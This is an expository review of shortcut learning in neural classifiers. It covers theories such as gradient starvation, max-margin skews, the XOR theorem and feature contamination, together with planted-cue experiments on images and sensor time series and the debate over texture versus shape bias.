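Simplicity bias describes which feature a network learns, and *gradient starvation* is a proposed mechanism for why it fails to learn the others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases in which a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one.

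The mechanism depends on the loss function. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let f(x) be the network's output, whose sign gives the predicted class. The *margin* of an example is m = y · f(x), which is positive when the prediction is correct and large when it is also confident. The usual loss for two classes, called logistic loss or cross-entropy, is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Its slope determines how strongly the example pulls on the weights:

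pull = 1 / (1 + eᵐ)

With logistic loss, the gradient with respect to an example's margin has magnitude 0.5 at a margin of zero, 0.12 at a margin of 2, and 0.0025 at a margin of 6. If a network learns one feature quickly, examples that contain it soon have large margins and contribute little to later gradients. If a second feature occurs mainly in those same examples, the network has little gradient left to learn it.

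*Gradient Starvation* (2020) turns this argument into a definition. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger reduces the network's final response to feature 2. In symbols, with s₁ for the strength of feature 1 and z₂* for the response to feature 2 at the end of training,

dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0

The paper proves this inequality for two features of unequal strength whose learning is coupled, in the *neural tangent kernel* regime, where networks are so wide that their weights barely move during training. The output is then approximately a linear function of the weights, which makes the proof manageable but leaves out much of how ordinary networks form features.

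Because the definition refers to the end point of training, longer training can't remove the effect. In a small experiment, two classes of points in a plane needed a curved boundary until the researchers shifted them slightly, so that a straight line could separate them with a gap of 0.1. The network then used only the horizontal axis. Longer training, a different optimizer and standard methods for preventing overfitting all failed to bring back the curved boundary. Starvation can also help when the dominant feature is the one that stays stable across domains, because it prevents the network from learning weaker, unreliable features.

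### Geometric and statistical skews

Earlier explanations assumed either that the core feature was only partly predictive or that the spurious feature was simpler. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, found these explanations too narrow and studied tasks in which neither assumption holds. In these tasks, the core feature determines the label through a linear boundary. The spurious feature takes only two values, predicts the label imperfectly, and is independent of the core feature within each class.

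A linear classifier trained on separable data with logistic loss gradually approaches the *max-margin* classifier. This is the linear rule whose weight vector has the smallest norm, or length, among those that give every training example a margin of at least 1. In the simplest version of the task, where the core feature equals the label, the max-margin classifier gives the spurious feature no weight, so this result doesn't explain why training would favour that feature.

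Nagarajan and colleagues found one answer in the geometry of real images. As a dataset grows, a max-margin classifier needs larger weights, possibly because a larger collection contains more hard cases. The minority group is small, so a classifier can separate it by the core feature with small weights. It can therefore keep its total weight low by using the spurious feature for the majority and just enough of the core feature for the minority. Let r be the norm needed to classify the minority by the core feature divided by the norm needed for the whole dataset. When the spurious feature is ±1, its weight in the max-margin classifier satisfies

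1 − 2√r ≤ w_spurious ≤ 1/r − 1

If r = 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8. Flipping the spurious feature then lowers an example's margin by at least 1.6, which is enough to misclassify an example whose margin was 1. Nagarajan and colleagues call the gap between the two norms a geometric skew. Longer training doesn't help, because it only brings the classifier closer to the max-margin rule. More data would help only if it brought r closer to 1.

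The other cause, a statistical skew, arises because training stops before it reaches its limit. Return to the simplest task, with both features equal to ±1 and the spurious feature agreeing with the label in a share p of examples. The first steps push the spurious weight up in proportion to 2p − 1, the amount by which agreement exceeds disagreement. Later steps reduce its relative importance, but by then most of the gradient has gone. With a closely related loss, e⁻ᵐ, and weights that start at zero, the weights at training time t are

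w_core = ½ [ ln(1 + 2pt) + ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t) ]

w_spurious = ½ [ ln(1 + 2pt) − ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t) ]

For p = 0.95, the spurious weight is 37% of the core weight at t = 100, 18% at t = 10,000 and 11% at t = 1,000,000. Longer training reduces the reliance on the spurious feature, but halving it takes about a hundred times as many steps. This classifier still labels all four combinations of features correctly, so changing only how often they occur would not lower its accuracy. At t = 100, it would fail in a domain where the spurious feature was about three times as large as in training.

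To isolate this second cause in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a dataset with equal majority and minority groups, then duplicated the majority examples until they outnumbered the minority ten to one. The copies added no new points, so the geometry stayed the same, but networks trained on the duplicated set relied more on the spurious feature. The researchers concluded that there is "no one unique mechanism" behind such failures, even in very simple tasks.

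### Why large margins can favor a shortcut

Puli and colleagues examined the preference for large margins in another linear problem. Each input contains the true label as the core feature, a spurious feature multiplied by a constant B, and many random numbers. With B = 10, the spurious feature is much larger in scale than the core feature, which imitates the observed tendency of networks to learn shortcuts first.

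In one experiment, a linear model trained on 1,000 examples in which the spurious feature agreed with the label 90% of the time classified every training example correctly. On test data where the feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy stayed below 50% even after 50,000 passes through the training set. It was right on about 90% of test examples where the spurious feature matched the label and about 30% of the others.

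A classifier can sometimes reach large margins with smaller weights by using a shortcut than by using the core feature. Consider an invented example with 5,000 training examples, each with 3,000 random inputs, where the spurious feature is wrong in only ten examples. A rule that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1 to give every example a margin of 1, so its squared norm is 1. The spurious feature is ten times larger and needs a weight of only 0.1, for a squared norm of 0.01, but this leaves the ten exceptions with a margin of −1. Each exception has its own pattern of random inputs, so small weights spread over these inputs can raise its margin to +1. These weights add about 4 × 10 / 3,000 = 0.013 to the squared norm. Compensating for their effect on the other examples raises the total to roughly 0.04, still far below 1.

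The max-margin classifier therefore relies on the shortcut for the majority and memorizes the exceptions. It fits all the training data, but the patterns it memorized don't help it classify new exceptions. Puli and colleagues proved that this happens whenever the minority is small enough, B is large enough and there are enough random inputs. The proof covers models with fewer weights than training examples, so the problem doesn't require an oversized model. They also proved that in this task, when there are fewer inputs than examples, a classifier with the same margin on every example must use only the core feature. In their experiments, loss functions that encourage equal margins reduced shortcut learning, which supports their explanation.

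The argument conflicts with simplicity bias over the role of margins. In the data that Shah and colleagues built, using several features would have produced a larger margin, yet the networks relied on a single simple feature and had a small margin. In the linear problem, training towards a large margin produces the shortcut. Both results can be correct, since one concerns nonlinear networks and the other linear models, but a bias towards large margins can't explain shortcuts in general.

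### The exclusive-or theorem

Most of these proofs assume either a linear model or a network whose weights stay close to their initial values. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, instead analyze a nonlinear network through a full run of ordinary SGD.

Each input consists of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two, y = −x₁x₂, which is +1 when they differ and −1 when they match. Neither x₁ nor x₂ alone gives any information about the label, so a model has to combine them. The third number, x₃, is the spurious feature. It equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples and is the opposite of the label in the remaining fraction λ, the minority group. The other d − 3 numbers are coin flips. XOR always gives the right answer, so under the informational explanation a model would not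 rely on x₃.

The network has two layers and p hidden units, or neurons:

f(x) = (1/p) · [ a₁ · max(0, w₁·x) + … + aₚ · max(0, wₚ·x) ]

Each neuron is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes a weighted sum of the inputs, w·x, and passes it on only if it is positive. Training adjusts both the incoming weights w and the outgoing weight a. Every step draws new examples, so longer training also means more data.

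LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into three phases, whose lengths depend on the learning rate η, the size of each step.

- **Phase Ia** lasts about √(log d / d) / η steps. At the start, a neuron's weight on x₃ may have the opposite sign to its outgoing weight. The gradient pushes the weight on x₃ through zero until the signs agree.
- **Phase Ib** lasts about log(log d) / η steps. The weight on x₃ now grows in proportion to its own size, and therefore exponentially. The weights on the XOR signal can grow at a similar proportional rate, but the constant part of their growth is smaller by a factor of about √d, so they fall far behind. By the end, the network's prediction almost always equals x₃.
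- **Phase II** takes up most of training. The growth of the weight on x₃ slows down, and the XOR signal remains suppressed.

The suppression follows from the pull of each example. In Phase II, majority examples have a margin of about +γ and minority examples a margin of about −γ, where γ increases with the square of the spurious weights. Both groups would teach the network XOR, because XOR is correct in both. Their combined pull is

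(1 − λ) / (1 + e^γ) + λ / (1 + e^−γ)

At γ = 0 the pull is 0.5. With λ = 0.001 and γ = 4, it falls to 0.019. Each majority example now contributes little because the network already classifies it confidently. The minority examples are all misclassified and each contributes nearly the maximum, but there are too few of them to add much to the total.

The ReLU makes the problem worse. When x₃ dominates a neuron's weighted sum, x₃ alone determines whether the neuron is active. The neuron is then linear on the inputs that activate it, and no linear function can compute XOR.

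According to the main theorem, accuracy is at least 1 − d^−C on the majority and at most d^−C on the minority, for a large constant C, after a number of steps proportional to log(d) / η, up to a smaller logarithmic factor. These bounds tend to 1 and 0 as the number of inputs, d, grows. Earlier work had shown that the same kind of network can learn XOR alone from roughly d times a power of log d examples. That amount of data is no longer enough when the shortcut is present.

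The theorem applies only if λ is much smaller than 1/log(d), so the minority share has to shrink toward zero as the number of inputs grows. The reason lies in the majority and minority's opposite effects on the spurious weight. That weight grows at a rate proportional to

1 − λ − 1 / (1 + e^−γ)

which reaches zero at γ* = ln((1 − λ)/λ). For λ = 0.01, this is a margin of about 4.6. If the minority share stays constant, γ eventually passes this point, the spurious weight starts to shrink, and the network may have another chance to learn XOR.

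LaBonte and Muthukumar offer preliminary evidence that it does. In simulations with 100 inputs and a sufficiently large λ, several neurons learned the XOR signal at around step 500, while a separate group of neurons still carried the spurious feature. *Complexity Matters* (2024) had already reported such separate subnetworks and found that stronger or simpler spurious features slow the learning of core features. If the core feature is present in the network but has too little influence, retraining only the last layer could correct the classifier.

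For a single idealized neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar also derive the time at which the signal overtakes the spurious feature:

τ* = ln( √γ* / s₀ ) / [ 2λ(1 − λ)γ* ]

Here s₀ is the initial size of the signal weight, and time is the number of steps multiplied by η. Taking s₀ = 0.01 gives:

| Minority share λ | Margin γ* at which spurious growth stops | Time for the signal to overtake |
|---|---|---|
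| 10% | 2.2 | 13 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 404 |

The formula ignores interactions among neurons, so these figures show how the delay grows as the minority shrinks, but not how long a real network would take. LaBonte and Muthukumar do not prove the result for a complete network.

### Strength, frequency and the optimizer

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition for a spurious feature to dominate early training. Let βˢ and βᶜ be the strengths of the spurious and core features, and let α be the majority's share of the data. The condition is

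βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ

When this condition holds, the expected margin is positive for every majority example and negative for every minority example during an initial period of training. To meet the condition, a spurious feature needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the core feature when the majority share is 95%, as in Waterbirds, but five times as strong when the share is 60%. The condition can't hold when the groups are equal in size.

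The same factor appears in the other proofs. In Nagarajan and colleagues' model, the first training step changes the spurious weight in proportion to 2p − 1. In the XOR model, the spurious weight's early growth is proportional to ½ − λ, which is half of 2α − 1. In all three models, a spurious feature's early advantage therefore depends on how much more often it matches the label than contradicts it.

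Fazla and Hashemi's proof again uses the neural tangent kernel regime and covers only the beginning of training. They also leave "strength" undefined, treating βˢ and βᶜ as unknowns, so nobody can check the condition on a new dataset before training. As supporting evidence, they trained a standard image network on Waterbirds and measured its response to birds and backgrounds separately. The response to the background settled much sooner, but they measured this on landbirds over land, the largest majority group.

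The order in which a model learns features also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares SGD with Muon, a newer optimizer that equalizes the size of updates across directions. In the paper's simplified models, SGD learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest, while Muon learns them all at once.

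One experiment compared SGD and Muon on images of handwritten digits, each with an added pixel whose position revealed the digit. When the pixel was faint, SGD learned the digit's shape first and relied on the pixel less than Muon did. When the pixel was bright, SGD favored the pixel, and Muon did better on images without it. How easy a feature is to learn therefore depends on the training procedure, and a bias toward strong features protects a model from the shortcut whenever the core feature is the stronger one.

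### When more data helps and when it hurts

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, combine the two explanations in one account of dataset size. They treat learning as data compression. A learner has to describe its rule and then correct the rule's errors, so the total cost of a rule for N examples is

cost = (bits to describe the rule) + N × (extra bits per example)

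A simple rule is cheap to describe but leaves more errors to correct. Consider three invented rules:

| Rule | Bits to describe it | Extra bits per example | Cheapest when N is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple spurious feature | 100 | 0.5 | Below 2,250 |
| Core feature | 1,000 | 0.1 | Between 2,250 and 90,000 |
| Core feature plus signs of the domain | 10,000 | 0 | Above 90,000 |

The lower threshold reflects simplicity bias, which more data can overcome. The upper threshold reflects the informational explanation. With enough data, the learner can recognize which domain an example comes from and use whatever predicts the label there, which may fail in a new domain. At dataset sizes between the two thresholds, the learner favours the core feature.

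Marty and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits that also carried a color and a small watermark. The color was a simple but unreliable cue to the label. The watermark was highly predictive, but using it meant memorizing many patterns. The dataset sizes at which networks switched between features had a correlation of 0.976 with the sizes the theory predicted. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts abrupt jumps.

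The theory doesn't explain why one feature is easier than another. Marty and colleagues estimate a rule's description length by training a network on that rule's feature alone and recording how quickly it learns. They then use these separate measurements to predict what happens when the features compete. They also assume that the candidate rules use separate sets of features, and acknowledge that real tasks often involve several partly predictive features that interact.

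### Learning features that predict nothing

All these theories begin with a background feature that predicts the label during training. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, argue that networks can fail in a new domain even when background features don't predict the label. In their model, core features determine the label and background features are independent of it, yet a two-layer ReLU network learns both.

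This happens because each neuron comes to respond mainly to one class. Suppose a background feature has an average value of 0.5 in both of two equally common classes. In a linear network, examples from one class push the feature's weight up by an average of 0.5, those from the other push it down by 0.5, and the effects cancel. If a ReLU neuron is active only for the first class, only the examples that push the weight up affect it. The neuron gradually acquires a positive weight on the background, even though the background does not help predict the class.

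This accumulation does no harm in the source domain, where the background contributes about equally to both classes. In the new domain, Zhang and colleagues make the background features negative, which lowers the neuron's total input. If the total drops below zero, the neuron switches off and its core features stop contributing too. They prove that the loss becomes small in the source domain but stays large in the new one. A linear network in the same setting does not accumulate the background features.

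Zhang and colleagues also tested real image models by training "student" networks to reproduce the internal representations of CLIP, a large image model that is robust to distribution shift. The students performed similarly to CLIP on familiar data, but on several datasets derived from ImageNet they closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary models and CLIP. Zhang and colleagues argue that shortcuts can't explain the remaining gap, because any spurious correlations in CLIP's representations should affect the students too. This may not follow, because a student that sees only source images could learn a new shortcut by using different cues to reproduce those representations.

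The theorem doesn't depend on that argument, but it assumes a severe shift. Every background feature lies between 0 and 1 in training and between −1 and 0 in the new domain, so the network is tested on values absent from its training data. Zhang and colleagues also say that more realistic data, more than two classes and more complicated networks still need to be studied.

Feature contamination matters for diagnosing failures because balancing the data would not prevent it. Suppose a network learns to recognise activities from students' watches, and the tilt of the watch on the wrist is unrelated to the activity. The network might still mix tilt into its neurons and lose accuracy on older people, whose watches sit at a different tilt. This failure would not involve a shortcut, since tilt never predicted the activity.

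### Applying the theorems to sensor data

A classifier does not necessarily use the stride just because the stride is sufficient to identify running. The XOR theorem describes a case in which the network relies on the shortcut even though the core feature is sufficient, the network can represent it, and the data would be enough to learn it on its own.

It is uncertain whether activity recognition resembles that case. When annotators label a photograph by looking at it, the image usually contains whatever determines the label. Annotators of movement may watch a video or follow a script of the activities, but the classifier receives only a few seconds of wrist motion, which may not determine the label. If it doesn't, speed may add real information in the source domain, and theories that assume a perfect core feature don't apply directly.

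Many of the proofs also give core and spurious features separate inputs and make them independent within each class. But speed and flight both affect the same accelerometer readings, and one person's faster runs may well have a longer flight phase. Speed is also continuous, while the spurious feature in several of the proofs takes only two values. The "weight on the spurious feature" therefore has no obvious counterpart in a network that receives a raw window of 768 numbers.

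Sample size is also harder to interpret in activity datasets, which contain overlapping windows from a few people, whereas the XOR analysis draws new, independent examples at every step. In the public dataset of 10,299 windows from 30 volunteers, a minority group of 5% would contain about 515 windows but might represent only one or two people. A network can't learn how slow runners differ from one another from 500 windows of one slow runner. If a training set contains no slow runs, the minority share is zero, and none of the corrections that the theories attribute to minority examples can occur.

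The theories suggest an experiment in which researchers could add slow runs from many people, train for different lengths of time, and measure how much the classifier still relies on speed. They would also need to test how well the other cues perform alone. If those cues match the full classifier's accuracy in the source domain and the classifier still relies on speed, training dynamics are the likelier explanation. If accuracy falls without speed, the result would fit the informational explanation, although a network that had failed to learn the harder cues would produce the same result.

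## Laboratory experiments with planted shortcuts

The most direct way to study a shortcut is to create one by adding a cue to the training data. Researchers choose how often the cue agrees with the label, train a classifier, and test it on data in which they have removed the cue or reversed its relation to the label. As a baseline, they train a second classifier on the unaltered data and test it on the same examples. Since the two training sets differ only in the cue, the researchers know that the cue caused any difference in accuracy.

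How far accuracy falls depends partly on whether the cue is removed, reversed or randomized in the test data. Suppose a spike appears in every positive training example and no negative ones, and a classifier relies on nothing else. If the test data contain no spikes, the classifier labels everything negative, and its accuracy is 50% when the classes are equally common. If the spikes instead appear in every negative test example and no positive ones, its accuracy is 0%. Removing the cue also makes the positive test examples unlike anything in training, which could cause other errors. Some researchers avoid this by keeping the cue in the test data but assigning it at random.

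### Colored digits and Waterbirds

Much of the early work used images. In one common test, researchers tint handwritten digits so that each digit usually has its own color in training. *Invariant Risk Minimization* used colored digits in 2019. Barsbey and colleagues use a version called Colored MNIST, in which the color agrees with the digit in 97.5% of the training images and is unrelated to it in the test images. ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, scored between 68% and 92% on this test depending on how they trained it, and up to 94% when they also penalized large weights.

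Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% on Waterbirds. Methods designed to reduce reliance on the background do better, averaging 78.4% across those considered in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024), with a standard deviation of 6.2 percentage points.

### One altered point in a time series

A cue in a time series, such as a sensor recording, can be as small as a single reading. In *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025) used 40 two-class datasets from the UCR archive, a public collection of time series. In each dataset, they put a small spike at the first reading of every positive training series and left the negative class and the test set unchanged. They trained ResNet18 once on the original data and once on the altered data.

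On GunPoint, a set of hand-movement recordings, test accuracy fell from 90% to 49%. A network that labeled every series without a spike as negative would score about 50% if the two classes were equally common.

For three other datasets, Coffee, Worms and Yoga, Ibarra and colleagues plotted test loss instead of accuracy. The spike raised the loss considerably in all three, but this does not show how many predicted labels changed, because loss also rises when a network becomes more confident in mistakes it was already making.

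They also measured how strongly each network responded to individual readings. For each class, they averaged the gradient of the loss with respect to each reading, then divided the largest average, ignoring its sign, by the sum over all readings. The result is the share of the response that falls on a single point. For the positive class it changed as follows:

| Dataset | Training series | Readings per series | Largest share, original data | Largest share, with spike |
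|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 28 | 286 | 3% | 11% |
| Worms | 181 | 900 | 1% | 30% |
| Yoga | 300 | 426 | 3% | 25% |
| GunPoint | 50 | 150 | 4% | 22% |

Ibarra and colleagues proposed using this share to detect shortcuts, with a threshold of 15%. This method identified the altered class in 19 of the 24 datasets that the spike had clearly affected, but not in Coffee.

In the other 16 datasets, the spike had no clear effect, even though it appeared in every positive training example and no negative one. The experiment can't show why, since it used one network and one kind of spike throughout. Many of the training sets were also tiny, and a network trained on only 28 examples may have had little chance to learn anything more subtle than the spike.

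### Sine waves in sensor recordings

Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Right on Time*, planted larger cues in four UCR datasets, including recordings of machinery and sleep. Each class had its own sine wave, whose frequency depended on the class number j:

cue = sin((2 + j) · π · t)

The time t must advance in fractions because the formula gives zero at every whole number. One version of the experiment replaced a stretch of each training series with the wave. The other added a fainter wave to the whole series. The test data contained no waves.

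Two networks were trained. FCN applies the same small filters all along the series, and OFA adapts a pretrained language model to time series. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, on the test data.

| Dataset and network | No cue | Wave in one stretch | Wave throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault Detection A, FCN | 99% | 74% | 87% |
| Fault Detection A, OFA | 98% | 53% | 72% |
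| FordA, FCN | 91% | 71% | 73% |
| FordA, OFA | 87% | 50% | 65% |
| FordB, FCN | 76% | 63% | 60% |
| FordB, OFA | 70% | 52% | 56% |
| Sleep, FCN | 62% | 10% | 27% |
| Sleep, OFA | 64% | 21% | 24% |

Accuracy fell in all 16 comparisons, but probably not always for the same reason. Without a cue, FCN reached only 68% accuracy on its own training examples from the Sleep data. With a wave in one stretch, it reached 100%, so the wave supplied information that the network had not found in the recordings. This fits the informational explanation of shortcuts. On Fault Detection A, both networks were almost perfect without the cue, so it could add very little, but they still relied on it, as theories about training dynamics predict.

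Replacing a stretch of readings with a wave deletes the information in those readings, so the classifier might lose some accuracy even if it ignored the wave. Adding the wave to the whole series avoids this problem. It also resembles speed more closely, since a person's pace affects an entire window of movement.

Kraus and colleagues ran similar tests on forecasting models, where the planted cue did not always do harm. With regular impulses in the training data, one model's error on electricity-transformer data was 0.46, compared with 0.47 without them.

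### Correlation strength and the minority group

The more strongly a planted cue correlates with the label, the smaller the minority group of examples where the two disagree. The spikes and sine waves left no minority group, so no training example penalized a network for relying on them.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied how predictive the background was in images from Waterbirds while keeping the birds themselves 99% predictive. As the background became more predictive, ResNet18 classified birds in their usual surroundings more accurately and the rest much less accurately. The best possible classifier would have been far less sensitive to this change.

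The number of minority examples matters as well as their share. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, trained networks on random subsets of Waterbirds. With very small subsets, average accuracy remained high but worst-group accuracy dropped substantially. A simple random tenth of the training set would keep the 95% agreement between backgrounds and labels but contain only about six of the 56 photographs of waterbirds on land.

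### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how often the feature alone gives the right label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it from the input. To vary the two independently, they generated each example from two numbers, a core feature and a spurious one, and embedded both in an input of 100 numbers. The core feature had a predictivity of 90%. Multiplying the spurious feature's contribution by 64 made it more available without adding information, because a classifier could undo the scaling by dividing by 64.

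A classifier should still make some use of the spurious feature in these data. When its predictivity is 85% and the two features have a correlation of 0.6 within each class, the best linear rule gives it about 41% of the core feature's weight. Hermann and colleagues therefore subtract the reliance of the optimal classifier from that of the network, and call the difference *shortcut bias*:

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

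When the spurious feature had 85% predictivity and 64 times the amplitude of the other feature, networks were clearly biased toward it, and deeper networks were more biased. When the two features were equally predictive, networks with nonlinear units were more biased than linear ones, which is consistent with a proof in the same paper.

The results also held for images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colors indicated the label, and made the circle larger. ResNet18 relied too much on the circle, even when the square's color predicted the label better. In the Waterbirds dataset, enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's color each improved accuracy on birds in unusual surroundings. This suggests that a classifier can rely on the background partly because it fills more of the image.

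Availability means something slightly different in each of these experiments, such as amplitude in one and area or color in another. Predicting a shortcut in a new dataset would require a common measure. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) use *prediction depth* in *Beyond Distribution Shift*. At each layer of a trained network, they find the training examples whose internal representations are most similar to that of a given example, and assign it their most common label. The prediction depth is the earliest layer after which this label no longer changes. A low average depth indicates an easy dataset.

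They then stacked pairs of small images, using the upper image as the cue and the lower as the core feature. The images were handwritten digits (MNIST), Japanese characters (KMNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-10). Each task had two classes, and both images always matched the label in training. The last column shows ResNet18's accuracy after the researchers blanked out the cue.

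| Cue (average depth) | Core feature (average depth) | Accuracy without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 99% |
| Digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 51% |
| Photographs (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98% |
| Digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 50% |
| Photographs (6.8) | Digits (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Characters with a white patch (1.1) | Digits (2.2) | 69% |

All six cues were perfectly predictive, so correlation strength can't explain the differences. The network ignored cues that were harder than the core feature and relied on cues that were easier. The last row is less clear because its standard deviation over four runs was 20 percentage points. When both features are very easy, chance differences between runs may therefore determine which one the network uses.

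Murali and colleagues also placed a white patch on the ten-class version of the Japanese characters, in a different position for each class. A network trained on these images scored about 8% on the original characters, slightly worse than guessing, while one trained without the patch scored about 98%.

### Architecture

One network can easily learn a cue that another can't detect. Murali and colleagues describe a task of sorting digits into odd and even. In training, a white patch sits at the bottom left of even digits and at the bottom right of odd ones. In testing, its position is random. A multilayer perceptron, which has separate weights for each pixel position, learns to use the patch and does poorly on the test. A Deep Sets network cuts the image into pieces, processes each piece separately and combines the results without regard to order, so it can't tell where the patch was and isn't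 misled by it.

This protection applies only to cues that depend on position. If the patch appeared on even digits and not on odd ones, a Deep Sets network could still use its presence to tell them apart. Ibarra and colleagues' spike was this kind of cue, since a network only had to detect the spike. Ignoring position also discards useful information, because the arrangement of the pieces helps to identify a digit.

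### Learning rate

Barsbey and colleagues varied the learning rate and found that higher rates generally reduced reliance on the planted cue. On Colored MNIST, the accuracy of ResNet50, a deeper version of ResNet18, ranged from 56% to 86% across learning rates, while that of a simple network with two hidden layers ranged from 73% to 76%. The effect was largest on Double MNIST, where each image contains a dim digit that determines the label and a bright one that usually matches it. ResNet50's accuracy there ranged from 42% to 96%.

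In these experiments, training continued until each network classified every training example correctly, so training accuracy did not show which networks had relied on the cue.

Their explanation is that large steps quickly make the network's outputs more extreme. While the network still follows the cue, its predictions become very confident, including the wrong ones for the minority group. This could help because an example with margin m pulls on the weights with strength 1 / (1 + eᵐ), so confident mistakes pull the hardest. For example, suppose a two-class network relies only on the cue and the minority is 2.5% of the data. If the margins are +2 on the majority and −2 on the minority, the minority supplies about 16% of the total pull. If the margins grow to +6 and −6, it supplies about 91%, and most of the pull is then against the shortcut.

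As supporting evidence, Barsbey and colleagues report that test accuracy was higher when minority examples made up a larger peak share of the loss during training. Puli and colleagues had suggested a different explanation, that large steps make the margins more equal across examples. Barsbey and colleagues found evidence against this on Colored MNIST and Double MNIST, where the average losses of minority and majority examples were closer together at low learning rates. They acknowledge that they do not have a complete explanation.

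### Choosing the training examples

Developers sometimes train on a selected part of their data to save computing time. Dharmasiri and colleagues tested how this affects shortcuts. They scored each example by the distance between a first network's predicted probabilities and the correct label, and kept 40% of the data. The table shows the worst-group accuracy of a network trained on the selected examples. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs.

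| Examples kept | Colored digits | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 62% | 58% | 59% |
| Balanced across groups | 84% | 83% | 71% |
| Hardest | 87% | 75% | 38% |
| Easiest | 0% | 30% | 79% |

On colored digits and Waterbirds, the majority examples are easy for the first network, so keeping only the easiest examples removes most of the minority. Discarding the activity windows that are hard for a first model could remove the slow runs in the same way.

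Keeping the hardest examples is not a reliable remedy. Hard examples can include wrong labels and unusual cases that teach the network little. When Dharmasiri and colleagues selected small subsets of CelebA with the same number of examples from each group, choosing the hardest examples within each group gave worst-group accuracy similar to or lower than choosing at random. Two training sets can therefore contain the same correlation and still produce classifiers that rely on it to different degrees.

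### Do image networks prefer texture?

Many papers on shortcuts cite a 2019 experiment by Geirhos and other colleagues, which suggested that image networks recognize objects by texture, whereas people go by shape. The researchers combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, for example a boat with the texture of a chair, and recorded which object the network named. The usual score counts only answers that match one of the two:

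shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) reports that people score 0.96. It also points out a flaw in the measure, which gives a perfect score to a model with ten shape answers, no texture answers and 90 wrong answers. Another problem, described in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), is that the supposed texture often contains recognizable outlines of the second object.

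Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that the texture covered the background as well as the object, which favored texture answers from the networks. The people in the original study answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them toward shape. Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a coarse grid for overall shape and a finer one for local shape. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter and removed color by converting images to gray. Twenty people and several networks classified 800 images into 16 categories.

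| Accuracy kept after disrupting | Overall shape | Local shape | Texture | Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outlines of parts, and that better training reduces this reliance.

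The comparison between shape and texture is weaker than it looks in the table, because the disruptions differed in strength. By the researchers' measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the finer shuffling left only about 18% of the shape. This difference may explain part of the gap between 80% and 28%. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces. However, other ways of weakening each feature gave similar patterns, and when the researchers suppressed two features at once, accuracy was highest if shape was the one left.

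*BareBones* (2026) still holds the older view, treating texture bias as established. It extends the test to models that process both images and text, and removes all color and surface detail. *The Shape of Events* (2026) takes a middle position. It still uses images with conflicting shape and texture, but interprets the results as a preference for one cue rather than strict reliance on it.

This distinction can reconcile much of the evidence. Suppose a network adds 3 points to a class for matching texture and 2 points for matching shape. It always follows texture when the two conflict, but if the texture disappears, shape still gives the right answer and accuracy doesn't fall. The 2019 experiment reversed a cue, while the 2025 experiment weakened it. A preference for texture would be dangerous in a domain where textures point to the wrong class, but might do little harm where they are only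 blurred.

The features a network relies on also depend on the task. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on satellite images relied more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs, and that networks trained on medical images relied more on color. In a satellite image, texture may be a large part of what distinguishes a field from a housing estate.

### Do the benchmarks agree?

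*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* found that methods that do well on one planted-cue test often do not do well on others, which suggests that the tests do not all measure the same weakness. Methods' worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with those on CelebA, and were negatively correlated with those on NICO++, another image benchmark. Results varied about as much on Waterbirds as on NICO++, so the disagreement did not arise because every method had reached the top score on one of the tests.

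Dharmasiri and colleagues' later results show a similar pattern, although they compare ways of selecting data rather than methods of removing shortcuts. Across their ten selections of 40% of the data, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds correlates at about 0.7 with worst-group accuracy on colored digits and at about −0.5 with that on CelebA. These correlations are rough because each is based on only ten pairs of results.

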